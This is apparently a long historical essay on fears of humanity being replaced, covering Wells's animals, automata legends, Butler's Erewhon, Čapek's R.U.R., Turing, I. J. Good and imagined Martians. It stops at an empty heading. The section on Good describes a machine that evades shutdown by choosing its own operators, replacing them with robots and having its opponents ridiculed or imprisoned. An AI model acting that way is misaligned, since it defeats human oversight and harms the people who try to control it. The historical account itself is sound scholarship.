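In Charles Darwin's theory, evolution had no goal. Humans were still latecomers, but the process that had produced them was still going on, and nothing marked them as its last stage. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin wrote that very few living species would leave descendants of any kind in the far future. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that the human mind differs from the minds of the higher animals in degree and not in kind. He thought that because humans had risen to their position instead of starting there, they might hope to rise further.

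His readers could conclude less cheerfully, as Samuel Butler did about machines, that if humans had won their rank, they could also lose it. If only a difference of degree separated humans from other animals, another lineage might reach the human level. But natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and a larger brain only occasionally does.

H. G. Wells took up the possibility more persistently than anyone. He had studied biology under Thomas Henry Huxley, a combative defender of Darwin, and he wrote about science for magazines before he was known for fiction. *The Early Science Journalism of H.G. Wells* (Hughes and Philmus, 1973) lists 60 of his articles, nearly all from before 1902. In one of them, "Zoological Retrogression" (1891), Wells warned that some humble creature might be evolving the ability to wipe out humanity, and that anyone predicting the "Coming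 Man" should also allow for a "Coming Beast".

### Wells's four successors

In *The Extinction of Man*, published in the *Pall Mall Gazette* in 1894, Wells argued that humans find their own extinction incredible out of mere egotism, since many fine animals have ruled the land or the sea without a rival and then vanished.

His evidence was the fossil record. The great reptiles of the Mesozoic had seemed as secure as humans do now, but they left no descendants when the once-obscure mammals became prominent. The sabre-toothed cats and other large mammals of South America disappeared near the height of their dominance. He claimed that no dominant species had ever been succeeded by its own descendants. A previously rare and unimportant type of animal usually took over, and most of the dominant species' close relatives died out too.

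Wells then proposed four candidates. The first was the crab. Some tropical crabs already live on land, and he saw no reason why they should not grow six feet long. At that size they could raid the shore and retreat into the sea. The second was a giant octopus that learns to eat shipwrecked sailors and then preys on holidaymakers at the seaside. The third was the African driver ant, which already empties whole villages on its marches, and which European settlers might allow to spread by killing off the animals that eat it. The last was a new disease. Earlier plagues had killed perhaps a third of the people in their path, and Wells thought a future one might kill them all.

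Of these four, only the ants threaten to surpass humans in intellect. Wells thought they were already highly intelligent and believed that their many species had more potential for strange developments than the single human species. The crabs are dangerous because they are large and aggressive, the octopus needs only a rudimentary intelligence and a hiding place in the sea, and the bacillus has no mind. Most of the essay is therefore about extinction rather than the fear of being outthought.

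Later research has also weakened parts of the argument from fossils and may have strengthened another. Palaeontologists now regard birds as living dinosaurs, so the ruling reptiles did leave descendants. Mammals spread after an asteroid struck the Earth, not by driving out the other dinosaurs. Many researchers now think that human hunters helped to kill off the large mammals of South America, which Wells believed had died out without any serious rival. If so, his example is much better than he knew, because a cleverer newcomer did arrive.

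A further weakness is that nearly every species that has ever lived is extinct, whether or not it was dominant. The record supports the view that humans will eventually die out, but it gives little reason to expect that a rival will be the cause, or that the end is near. Modern biologists tend to separate the question of whether humans will die out from the question of what might replace them. In The Conversation's *What species would become dominant on Earth if humans died out?* (2016), Luc Bussière considers it very likely that humans will disappear long before the Sun destroys life on Earth, and asks which species might become dominant once humans are already gone.

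### Insect societies

Wells's readers would have found the ants the least fanciful of the four. Darwin had called the ant's brain one of the most marvellous atoms of matter in the world, perhaps more marvellous than the human brain. His neighbour John Lubbock, a banker and member of Parliament, kept ant colonies between panes of glass and marked individual ants with paint. In *Ants, Bees, and Wasps* (1882), Lubbock wrote that apes are closest to humans in body, but that ants have a fair claim to rank next to us in intelligence. He cited their large communities and roads, and noted that some species keep other insects as livestock or slaves.

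Lubbock's experiments made ants look less intelligent than this verdict suggests. He wanted to know whether ants recognise their nestmates by a password, so he made some of them too drunk to give one. Sober ants from the nest carried most of their drunken companions home and dropped most of the drunken strangers into water, which showed that they needed no password. In another test, he hung honey just above a heap of earth, then removed enough earth to leave a gap of about a third of an inch. The ants could have closed the gap by moving a few grains, but they walked round by a paper bridge more than ten feet long instead.

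The astronomer Harlow Shapley timed ants running along their trails at the Mount Wilson observatory in California. In papers from the 1920s, he reported that their speed depended so closely on temperature that he could use them as a thermometer. Like Lubbock's honey test, this finding made the individual ant look more like a mechanism than a citizen, however impressive the colony was.

Wells gave the ants what Lubbock had found they lacked. Eisenstein (1976) notes in *The Time Machine and the End of Man* that Wells often drew on his old essays for stories, and the ants from his 1894 essay return in *The Empire of the Ants* (1905). In the story, the Brazilian government sends a gunboat up a tributary of the Amazon to help a town that ants have overrun. The captain, Gerilleau, thinks the mission is ridiculous because, in his experience, fighting ants enter a house, eat the cockroaches and fleas,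 and leave it clean for the owner. But Holroyd, the ship's English engineer, has heard that these ants are different.

They find a drifting boat with dead men aboard. Gerilleau orders his lieutenant onto it, and the ants kill the lieutenant with their venom. Some of the ants have large heads, seem to direct the others, and carry equipment strapped to their bodies. At the town, Gerilleau does not dare to land his men. He fires the ship's big gun at the houses, achieves nothing, and goes back for orders. The narrator has since heard that the ants use fire and metal and keep records much like books, and he expects them to reach Europe by 1950 or 1960 at the latest.

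In Wells's story, Holroyd reasons that humans went from barbarism to mastery of the Earth in a few thousand years, and he sees no reason why ants, which already have a language and an intelligence, should not advance too. He imagines them starting to store knowledge, as people do in books, and in the story this change is enough to turn them from a pest into a rival civilisation.

It is also the change that looks hardest for real ants. Michael Chorost argued on Centauri Dreams in 2015 that a colony's shared memory is only short-term. Ants can keep a scent-marked trail to food, but the information vanishes when they disperse and the scent evaporates. A language needs a large store of words that is stable but easy to alter. In 1926, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave a physical reason to doubt that a single insect could grow large enough to compete with us. Air reaches an insect's tissues mostly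 by soaking in through fine tubes, which works badly over more than about a quarter of an inch.

Ants have also had a long time to develop. The biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, whose work is the subject of Harvard Magazine's *Stinging the Dinosaurs* (2008), estimate that social insect colonies have been among the dominant forms of life in most land habitats for at least 50 million years, judged by total weight and effect on other species. Some earlier ants already resembled modern ones. This long success without books or metal counts against Holroyd's expectation, though not decisively, since primates also went tens of millions of years without either. It also shows that animals can be dominant in one sense without displacing humans from anything.

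### Who expected to be replaced

Nobody seems to have counted how many writers expected animals to replace humanity, but the few well-known works that rank animals above humans or imagine them taking over divide fairly clearly by date. Plutarch, the Brethren, Rorarius and Montaigne used animals to attack human pride, and none of them predicted that animals would replace humans. After Darwin, replacement became a recognisable theme, though a large share of the early examples are by Wells. Besides the essays and the ant story, he put giant crabs on a beach in the far future of *The Time Machine* (1895) and man-eating cephalopods off the coast of Devon in "The Sea Raiders" (1896).

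Even Wells was partly teasing, though he presented his four successors to humanity as real possibilities. In his 1894 essay he attacks complacency, much as Montaigne had done, and mocks people who assume they will have dinner at seven for ever and ever. He ends by complaining that London reviewers would call humanity's replacement impossible if a poor author put it in a story.

Others used insects purely for satire. In 1920 the American ant specialist William Morton Wheeler published a letter supposedly from the king of a termite colony, who explains how his people solved the social problems that still trouble humans. The entomologist Leland Howard seriously warned in *The Insect Menace* (1931) that insects were competing with humanity for the Earth's food, but he meant crop pests, whose threat did not depend on intelligence.

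The novel *War with the Newts* (1936), by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, came closest to combining the two purposes. In it, people discover intelligent newts, breed them by the million as cheap underwater labour, and sell them weapons. When the newts need more shallow water to live in, they begin to sink the continents, and human businesses go on supplying them. Čapek said the book grew out of the thought that evolution might have produced some other civilised species instead of us. He also insisted he was describing the world of 1936, not predicting the future.

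## Thinking machines, from ancient legend to the first computers

Machines were a more plausible successor to humanity than ants, because engineers were visibly improving them every year. The fear that machines will outthink people and then take their place is hard to find before the 1860s. People often date the fear of intelligent machines back three thousand years, to roughly the time of Homer. Stories about artificial beings are nearly that old, but the beings in the early stories are rarely both clever and dangerous.

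### Talos, talking heads, the golem and Frankenstein's creature

The oldest thinking machines in Greek literature are harmless. The earliest example in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (Barthelmess and Furbach, 2014) comes from the *Iliad*, where the smith-god Hephaestus has golden handmaids with reason, speech and the learning of the immortals. The handmaids do as he asks, and nobody in the poem worries about them.

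Talos, the dangerous machine of Greek myth, is a bronze giant who circles Crete three times a day and throws rocks at approaching ships. In the earliest surviving versions, he is dangerous only because he is strong. He obeys his orders and is easy to outwit. In the *Argonautica* of Apollonius of Rhodes, from the third century BC, the sorceress Medea bewitches him so that he scrapes his ankle on a rock and his vital fluid runs out. In another version, she promises to make him immortal and then pulls out the nail that holds the fluid in.

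Medieval legends of talking heads come closer to a fear of intellect. Around 1125, more than a century after Gerbert of Aurillac's death, the English monk William of Malmesbury wrote that Gerbert, who became Pope Sylvester II in 999, had owned a metal head that answered yes or no. Gerbert asked it whether he would die before singing mass in Jerusalem, and it said no. He avoided the city but forgot that a church in Rome was also called Jerusalem, and after saying mass there he fell ill and died. The head knows more than its owner, and its answer ruins him. But William connects the head with the stars and Gerbert's magic with the devil, so the superior knowledge seems to come from outside the metal, much as Augustine believed a pagan oracle's did.

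Other heads are merely annoying or disappointing. In a later legend, Aquinas smashes a talking statue that his teacher Albertus Magnus had made, in some versions because it would not stop chattering. In Robert Greene's play *Friar Bacon and Friar Bungay* (about 1589), Roger Bacon works for seven years on a brass head and then sleeps through the few words it speaks.

The golem, an artificial man of Jewish legend, was physically harmless for most of its history. In the Babylonian Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, who finds that the man cannot speak and returns him to dust. Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, found that the golem became a physical danger only in stories from the seventeenth century. In a story that a Christian writer recorded in 1674, a rabbi's golem grows every day until the rabbi can no longer reach its forehead to erase the letter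 that keeps it alive. He orders it to take off his boots, erases the letter when it bends down, and dies when the clay falls on him.

In the best-known version of the golem legend, Rabbi Loew of Prague forgets to deactivate his golem on the Sabbath and it runs wild. This version did not appear in print until the nineteenth century, more than two hundred years after the rabbi's death. The golem in these stories, which usually cannot talk, is dangerous because it is strong and its owner loses control of it.

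In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), by contrast, the artificial being is intelligent as well as willing to do harm. He learns to speak by eavesdropping on a family, and he reads Milton and Plutarch. But he kills with his hands, and as Barthelmess and Furbach point out, he is not violent at first. He turns on people because they reject him and because Frankenstein will not make him a companion. The danger, which was in the story from the first edition, is therefore mostly his strength and revolt.

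She also introduced a danger to all of humanity. Frankenstein begins making a companion for his creature but destroys her because he imagines the pair having children, a "race of devils" that might threaten human existence. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, who have written a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, highlight this passage in their chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*. The novel appeared soon after people first began to take human extinction seriously, by Moynihan's account. But Frankenstein worries about the creatures' numbers and malice, and hardly at all about their intelligence.

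### Whether the builders of automata were afraid

Barthelmess and Furbach's view is nearly the opposite of the claim about three thousand years of fear. In examples from Homer to the eighteenth century, they find no hint that the people who designed or built automata expected any danger from them. Their examples include Leonardo da Vinci's design for a walking lion and eighteenth-century androids that could write letters, draw or play music. They think the fear came instead from a religious tradition in which God punishes people for trying to be like him, as at the Tower of Babel, and from the industrial revolution, which made many workers' lives worse and drove the Luddites to smash machines.

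They are probably right about the builders, but a few examples cannot prove it, and some of theirs are poor. Hephaestus is a mythical character, and the builder of the chess-playing Turk knew that a man hidden inside was operating it. The genuine automata gave people little reason for fear. The mechanical boy that the Swiss watchmaker Pierre Jaquet-Droz finished in the 1770s could write any short text its operator had set up in advance, but could do nothing else.

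A better example for their case is the German inventor John Adolphus Etzler, whom Taylor and Dorin's history discusses in its *Afterword* (2024). In 1833 Etzler proposed machines that would make more machines, and his financial calculations assumed their number would grow tenfold every year. He thought they could free everyone from work within ten years. Thousands paid to join his emigration society, and over two hundred went to Venezuela to found a settlement, where at least 23 died. Etzler would probably have had more trouble finding members if people had generally been frightened of machines that multiply.

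Barthelmess and Furbach also conclude that robots are no real menace, because the fear of them comes from culture and religion. But a religious origin does not make a fear mistaken, and the explanation fits the golem badly. The story of Babel is much older than the Talmud, but the golem of legend did not start hurting people until the seventeenth century. Barthelmess and Furbach expect less fear in Japan, where Shinto has no rule against creating life, but report that experiments with Japanese and American university staff found no difference. They suggest this may be because the participants were all highly educated.

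### Butler's argument

By the 1840s factories had made the idea of machines making other machines familiar, and the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli called it the "mystery of mysteries" in his novel *Coningsby* (1844). Samuel Butler combined the idea with evolution after reading *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand. In 1863 he wrote to a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius, about what would succeed humanity as ruler of the Earth. He expanded the argument in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that abolished most machinery after one of its professors wrote a "Book of the Machines".

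In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler assumed that machines descend from one another with modifications, as species do. He traced all machinery back to the lever, and the watch back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He even found useless remnants of older organs in machines, such as the small knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe, which had once been a broad foot that kept the hot bowl off the table. In his account, people do for machines what natural selection does for animals, by keeping and copying the designs that serve them.

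The next premise is that machines improve much faster than living things. Butler compared the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, and said that animals and plants had progressed slowly by comparison. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. The professor in *Erewhon* adds that we cannot rely on machines staying unconscious just because they are unconscious now, since a mollusc has not much consciousness either. He fears the speed at which machines are becoming something different, rather than any machine that already exists.

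Butler argued that people depend on machines more every day, and that more and more people spend their lives tending them. The professor writes that machines "serve that they may rule", and reckons that if people lost all their machines at once, along with the knowledge of how to build more, they would be extinct in six weeks. He also argues that people can't easily give machines up, because anyone who does loses out to competitors who keep them.

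An obvious objection is that machines cannot reproduce. The professor replies that other machines already make most machines. He says it does not matter that they need human help, because red clover too needs bees to reproduce.

In the 1863 letter, Butler concluded that people should declare war on machines and destroy every one of them immediately. If that was already impossible, he wrote, this proved that human servitude had begun. The professor wants his readers only to stop the process while they still can. The Erewhonians take his advice, after a civil war that kills half the population. They destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a limit they settle on after long arguments about whether to spare a type of clothes mangle.

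Butler described a future in which humans would lose their rule over the Earth but not their lives. They would be to machines what dogs and horses are to humans, and would probably be better off than before, because machines would need people to feed, repair and breed them. He admitted that this security would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought people wanted more than anything to bring about.

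In Butler's account, people decide which machines survive. The professor argues that this does not ensure machines that suit people, because people choose machines for material gain at the expense of their other interests, and no one ever chooses the overall result. This explains well how a society could become dependent on machines without deciding to. It gives much less support to the idea that machines would acquire minds, for which Butler offers only the analogy with evolution.

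### The reply in *Erewhon*, and whether Butler was serious

A second writer in *Erewhon* replies that machines are human limbs. Other animals keep their limbs attached to their bodies, but humans leave some of theirs lying about the world, and a spade is just a longer forearm. On this view, a revolt of the machines makes as little sense as a revolt of one's own arm. Butler had tried out the idea in an 1865 article, *Lucubratio Ebria*, in which he called people children of the plough, the spade and the ship. The second writer does worry that machines will make the weak as capable as the strong, so that the human body gradually wastes away.

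The reply that machines are like limbs is convincing for spades, which do nothing until their owners move them. It doesn't answer the professor's argument that machines are starting to move themselves.

Butler denied having meant the warning. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the takeover theory "obviously absurd" and said that he had first developed it for fun, then put it into *Erewhon* to show how easily an ingenious writer can make an absurd claim sound plausible. His secret target, he said, was the theologian Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which argued from the order of nature to the government of God. Samuel Butler hinted at this target without naming it in his preface to the novel's second edition. In a later letter he told Darwin that this edition would make clear he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

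Taylor and Dorin still assume that the passages in *Erewhon* represent Butler's own thinking, because he developed them from his earlier articles. That is weak evidence, since by his own account the idea started as a joke. But his denials are not neutral either, because reviewers had accused him of ridiculing Darwin and he was writing to Darwin to apologise.

A preface that Butler added in 1901 suggests that he believed the reply and not the warning. He wrote there that his second newspaper article, apparently *Lucubratio Ebria*, had treated machines from a different point of view, and that this view had led him to a theory he still believed to be sound. His readers were not frightened either. The first edition sold out in about three weeks, but reviewers took the machine chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense.

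### Eliot and Čapek

Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described another evolving machine to a Cambridge discussion club around 1867. Its brain was a set of wheels joined by bands. When two wheels turned together, the band between them tightened, which let the machine learn by association. Marshall supposed that such machines might reproduce and undergo natural selection, and that a very powerful one might discover laws unknown to humans. He was trying to explain how minds work, and Taylor and Dorin give no indication that the prospect worried him.

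In *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), the novelist George Eliot took the idea much further than Butler had. She wrote a dialogue between a gloomy narrator and his cheerful friend Trost, who promises that machines will soon do all the unpleasant work. The narrator has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. He has also heard of a machine for drawing correct conclusions, and he begins to fear that humans' inventions will put them out of work.

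Trost gives the same reply as Butler's second writer, that machines are extensions of the human body and will always need people to build and run them. The narrator answers that if better machines need less tending, as Trost has often said, then at some point they may need none, and could repair and reproduce themselves. Humans would meanwhile have grown feeble from lack of work. He compares them to people in fables who command demons or jinn and cannot find enough for the spirits to do. In the end natural selection would favour the machines, and humans would die out.

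Eliot's narrator moves from the loss of work to the loss of existence, without any hatred or revolt. He also separates intellect from consciousness. His machines surpass humans in everything they do but feel nothing, and he imagines a planet full of silent speeches with nobody "even to enjoy the silence". Butler's machines are calm and contented rulers, whereas Eliot's would leave a world in which nothing mattered to anyone, which is close to what Moynihan means by extinction.

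Eliot did not present this as a prediction. When Trost angrily asks whose premises these are, the narrator says they are floating about in the air and "Nobody really holds them". Butler thought she had copied *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think she could have reached the idea independently, since she knew Darwin and had read him within days of publication. They allow that she may instead have been alluding to Butler on purpose.

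Karel Čapek brought the subject to a much larger audience with his play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. His robots are artificial people made from a synthetic living material, not metal machines. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes how a factory mass-produces them to replace human workers, leaving out feelings as superfluous. When one of the factory's scientists experiments with giving them pain and irritability, they come to despise their masters and rebel.

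In the play, the humans trapped in the factory can bargain only with the secret formula for the living material, which the robots need to make more of their kind. Taylor and Dorin note that, of the early authors they discuss, only Čapek seriously considered whether people could control how machines reproduce. The control fails because the formula has been burned, and the robots kill everyone except one man. At the end two robots fall in love, and the survivor sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

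The robots in Karel Čapek's play R.U.R. say they are cleverer and stronger than humans, so the play contains the idea of surpassing humanity. But they win because there are so many of them and because governments have armed them as soldiers. People had also stopped having children once robots did all the work. The robots displace humans in every way, from their jobs to their existence, but not because of their intellect. A revolt of resentful workers had an obvious meaning in 1920, three years after the Russian Revolution.

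### Taylor and Dorin's three categories

Taylor and Dorin sort the early visions of evolving machines by what happens to humans. Their first and most prominent category is takeover, in which machines replace humans as the dominant intelligent species. Butler, Eliot and Čapek belong here, along with several writers for American magazines of the 1920s and 1930s. Not all of these writers were pessimists. In John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), invaders from space, rather than the machines, kill off humanity, and the last two humans console themselves that the machines will carry on after them. But Taylor and Dorin find that none of the writers who imagined a friendly partnership was fully convinced by it.

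The second category concerns human evolution. In *Erewhon*, Eliot's dialogue and E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people decline because machines do everything for them. In *Lucubratio Ebria* and the scientist J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), people improve themselves by adding machines to their bodies.

The third category is about how people would live. Some writers imagined humans serving the machines, and others imagined humans with endless leisure. Forster's characters sit alone in underground rooms exchanging ideas until the Machine that feeds them breaks down. In another Campbell story, *The Machine* (1935), a thinking machine looks after a whole planet so well that its inhabitants become helpless and worship it. The machine then leaves so that they can learn to manage without it.

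The categories overlap, since in Eliot's dialogue machines take over partly because humans have declined. They also show that takeover was only one of several fears, and many writers worried more about comfort than about being conquered. Taylor and Dorin conclude that today's debates about AI continue a conversation that is more than 150 years old. This conclusion describes the themes well, although they searched mainly in English and looked specifically for evolving machines. The conclusion is also much weaker than the claim that one cause explains the fear throughout. Several of these writers read one another, and Forster acknowledged Butler's influence.

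### Turing and Good

Alan Turing, who had helped to lay the foundations of computer science, made the same prediction in 1951 without Butler's disclaimers. Working computers existed by then. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI, quotes a talk in which Turing said that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He referred to *Erewhon* and said that people should therefore expect machines to take control at some stage. He thought this would probably happen if thinking machines were possible at all. He supposed that they would learn from experience, never die, and sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

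In a BBC radio broadcast the same year, Turing compared the danger from machines to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us. He said hardly anyone disputes that this could happen in theory, but we have lived with these animals for so long without their becoming much cleverer that we have stopped worrying. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He said people would feel greatly humbled even if they could keep machines under control by switching off the power at the right moments.

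The belief that a lesser thing cannot produce a greater one outlasted belief in the great chain of being. As late as 1891, the American author Wilford Hall argued that no inventor expects a machine to evolve inventions more complex than itself. The mathematician John von Neumann rejected this view in lectures in 1949. He held that simple automata can make only things simpler than themselves, but that automata above a certain level of complexity can make others more complex than themselves, and that this process can become explosive.

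I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing to break German codes during the war, applied this kind of reasoning to intelligence. He described the idea in 1959, and its best-known version appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
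3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that humans need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

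The third step follows from the first two. The fourth also assumes that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. If every machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the fiftieth successor is more than a hundred times as good as the first machine. But if each gain is half the size of the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines level off at about 21% better than the first. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but his definitions do not rule out the second case.

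In Good's argument, unlike Butler's, Eliot's or Turing's, the machine does the improving. Butler has humans improve the machines, Eliot has natural selection eventually take over, and Turing's machines learn without redesigning themselves. Magazine writers had used the idea in stories before Good made it into an argument whose steps people could examine. S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) has machines that design their own offspring, and the thinking machine in Campbell's 1935 story begins with orders to make better versions of itself. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin observe that these writers already treated self-design as a way for machines to evolve faster.

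The change also removes the two reassurances in Butler's letter. Butler's machines could advance only as fast as human inventors worked, but a machine that designs its own successors does not have that limit. His machines also had to treat people well because they needed them, but a machine that can build and maintain its successors as well as design them does not need people. Waiting to smash the machines until they look threatening is also no use if the last stage is very quick.

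Good wrote in 1959 that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he explained why being ready to cut off the power might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and have them well paid. It could then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed, or later imprisoned. He wanted an association to study the problem and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

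In the same 1970 paper, Good considered a future much like the one in Eliot's dialogue, in which humans are extinct and unconscious machines carry on a complex society. He called this a zombie world and gave it a value of zero, which he thought was better than the value of societies in which most people had lived in misery. In 1982 he suggested that people might have to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics.

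Good became more pessimistic in old age. He had opened his 1965 paper by saying that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) quotes a 1998 autobiographical note in which Good, writing in the third person, suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared humans to lemmings.

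## Extraterrestrials as superior minds

Unlike an ultraintelligent machine, which somebody must first build, a greater mind on another planet might already have existed for millions of years. Many educated Europeans of the eighteenth century believed in such minds and found the idea humbling or even cheering. Fear came towards the end of the nineteenth century, when writers gave extraterrestrials a reason to leave their own planets.

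### Kant and Voltaire

In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), Immanuel Kant explained how the Sun and planets could have condensed out of scattered matter. In an appendix, he argued that the inhabitants of the planets are more intelligent the farther they live from the Sun.

Kant believed, based on Newton's calculations, that planets farther from the sun consist of lighter material. He inferred that their inhabitants do too, because weak sunlight could stir only bodies made of fine, elastic matter. He thought the mind depended on the body, since it matures as the body grows and fades in old age, and he blamed human error and vice on stiff fibres and sluggish fluids. He therefore expected inhabitants of Saturn to think faster and more clearly than humans, and those of Mercury to think more slowly. Kant saw Jupiter's ten-hour day as support for this, since five hours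 of daylight would barely give a human time to dress and eat but would be enough for a quicker creature.

He called the conclusion almost certain, but it depends on a guess that low-density planets produce beings with quick nerves. Jupiter and Saturn have low densities because they consist mostly of hydrogen and helium, and there is no reason to think this would affect the nerves of their inhabitants.

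Kant in effect extended the great chain of being, with its fixed ranks, across the solar system and put humans in the middle. He wrote that the people of the outer planets would see Newton as we see an ape, while on Mercury even a Greenlander or a "Hottentot" would pass for a Newton, so he was ranking human peoples as well as planets. He expected people to be jealous of the cleverer beings on Jupiter, but believed that thinking of those on Venus and Mercury would calm them. He did not suggest that any of these beings would displace another, because he thought each kind could live only on its own planet, and that the people of Earth and Venus would die if they changed places.

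Voltaire's *Micromegas* (1752) is a satire in which superior beings visit Earth. Micromegas, who comes from a planet of the star Sirius, is 120,000 feet tall and has almost a thousand senses. He and a smaller companion from Saturn need a microscope to find a ship full of philosophers in the Baltic, and he offers them his protection. When he hears that 100,000 people in hats are fighting 100,000 in turbans over some piles of mud, he is so angry that he wants to crush the whole anthill in three steps, but a philosopher tells him not to bother because humans are destroying themselves quickly enough.

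The humans at first impress their visitors by working out Micromegas's height and agreeing on the distance to the Moon, but they all disagree about the soul. When a follower of Aquinas says that the whole universe exists for mankind, the visitors laugh so hard that the humans' ship falls into a trouser pocket. Voltaire's giant could easily exterminate humanity, but he wants nothing that humans have, and the story mocks human pride.

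### An older Mars and colonial war

The theory of evolution suggested that one species might be cleverer than another because it had been developing for longer, and Mars seemed to have had more time than the Earth. Kant had helped to originate the theory that planets condense out of a cloud, which implied that a small outer planet would cool early and could have had life while the Earth was still molten.

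Percival Lowell, a wealthy Bostonian who built an observatory in Arizona in 1894, portrayed Martians as a people who had had longer to develop than humans and were more advanced, but who posed no threat to them. The Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli had reported straight lines on the planet in 1877. In *Mars* (1895), Lowell argued that these were strips of vegetation along canals, which the Martians had dug to bring water from the melting polar caps to their deserts. He came to believe that the builders had given up war, because the network covered the whole planet and hostile nations could hardly share one water supply.

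The canals did not exist, and The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, calls them "motivated illusions". In 1903, the British astronomer Walter Maunder and the schoolmaster J. E. Evans reported asking schoolboys to copy pictures of Mars that contained no canals. Boys sitting at a certain distance drew straight lines anyway, because the eye joins small details it cannot quite make out. In 1907, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace objected that open canals across the Martian desert would be the work of madmen, since the water would evaporate on the way.

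H. G. Wells kept the idea of Mars as an old, dying planet but made its people dangerous. *The War of the Worlds* (1898) opens with Martians studying humans much as a man with a microscope might study the creatures in a drop of water. The image is close to Voltaire's, but Wells's Martians have "intellects vast and cool and unsympathetic", and they envy humans their warmer planet because their own is freezing.

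The narrator then asks readers not to judge the invaders too harshly. Humans had destroyed the dodo, he says, and European settlers had wiped out the Tasmanians within fifty years, so humans could hardly complain if the Martians made war in the same spirit. (Aboriginal Tasmanians still exist, though colonisation killed most of the population.) The comparison put Wells's British readers in the position of people their own empire had conquered. It also gave them reason to expect little mercy from a different species, since humans had shown so little to each other.

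Wells's Martians are little more than large brains with tentacles, and Earth's gravity makes them so heavy they can barely crawl. They win with heat rays, poison gas and walking machines. Their advantage is therefore entirely intellectual, which was not true of the giant crabs and octopuses in Wells's 1894 essay. An artilleryman in the novel says it never was a war, "any more than there's war between man and ants". He expects the Martians to breed humans for food and keep some as pets. Bacteria eventually kill the Martians, so humanity survives by luck.

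In Kurd Lasswitz's German novel *Two Planets* (1897), Martians who are wiser and more ethical than humans take over the government of Europe, partly for its own good. Humans survive but lose their self-rule, and ruling them corrupts the Martians.

### The Brookings study

In November 1959, NASA hired the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, to propose studies of how space exploration might affect society. Donald Michael directed the work. Brookings delivered the report at the end of 1960, and a committee of the House of Representatives reprinted it in 1961. Only about two of its 186 pages dealt with the discovery of extraterrestrial life, according to Brookings's *Communications, Technology, and Extraterrestrial Life*. The 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds* was still fresh in people's minds, according to *The Psychologist*.

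The study is famous mainly for the claim in *Summary of Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities* (Michael, Baranson and colleagues, 1960) that societies sure of their place in the universe had disintegrated "when confronted by a superior society", while others had survived but changed. The full report's wording was more careful. *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial life, quotes a passage from it in which the societies fell apart when they had to associate with unfamiliar peoples who had "different ideas and different life ways", but the passage does not describe those peoples as superior. The difference matters because a society might break up under the strain of new ideas without having met anyone cleverer.

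The evidence for either version was thin. The separate volume of notes, *Footnotes for Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities* (1960), does not name any society that collapsed. It only suggests that comparing how "primitive societies" had responded to technologically advanced ones might be useful, and adds that some of them had thrived. Michael and his colleagues admitted that they had lacked the time, resources and social theory to do much research to support their speculation. They did have a survey of about 100 legislators and 100 students in each of Brazil and Finland. Between 5% and 15% of each group thought that discovering an alien civilisation would improve the chances of reconciliation between East and West, which has no bearing on whether societies collapse.

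In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, the report also considered calmer outcomes. The discovery might unite humanity, or it might become just another fact of life, since an exchange of radio messages would take years. The notes suggest that much more intelligent beings might not want contact with us, and that scientists and engineers might suffer most from discovering them, because a better understanding of nature could overturn all their theories. Most *Saturday Review* readers who were surveyed skipped a question about superior life, and Michael and colleagues wondered whether the idea was too foreign to them or made them anxious.

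They considered preparing the public by encouraging people to think about how intelligent porpoises might be, but doubted this would work well, because Americans would find an animal from Earth, even one as clever as a human, less threatening than an alien "being".

UFO enthusiasts left out most of these qualifications. Michael and his colleagues had called the consequences unpredictable, but a newsletter from the time, reproduced in *Brookings Report, 1960* (Ridge, 2006), told members of a UFO group that the discovery could bring "even the collapse of our civilization".

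### Whether to send messages to other stars

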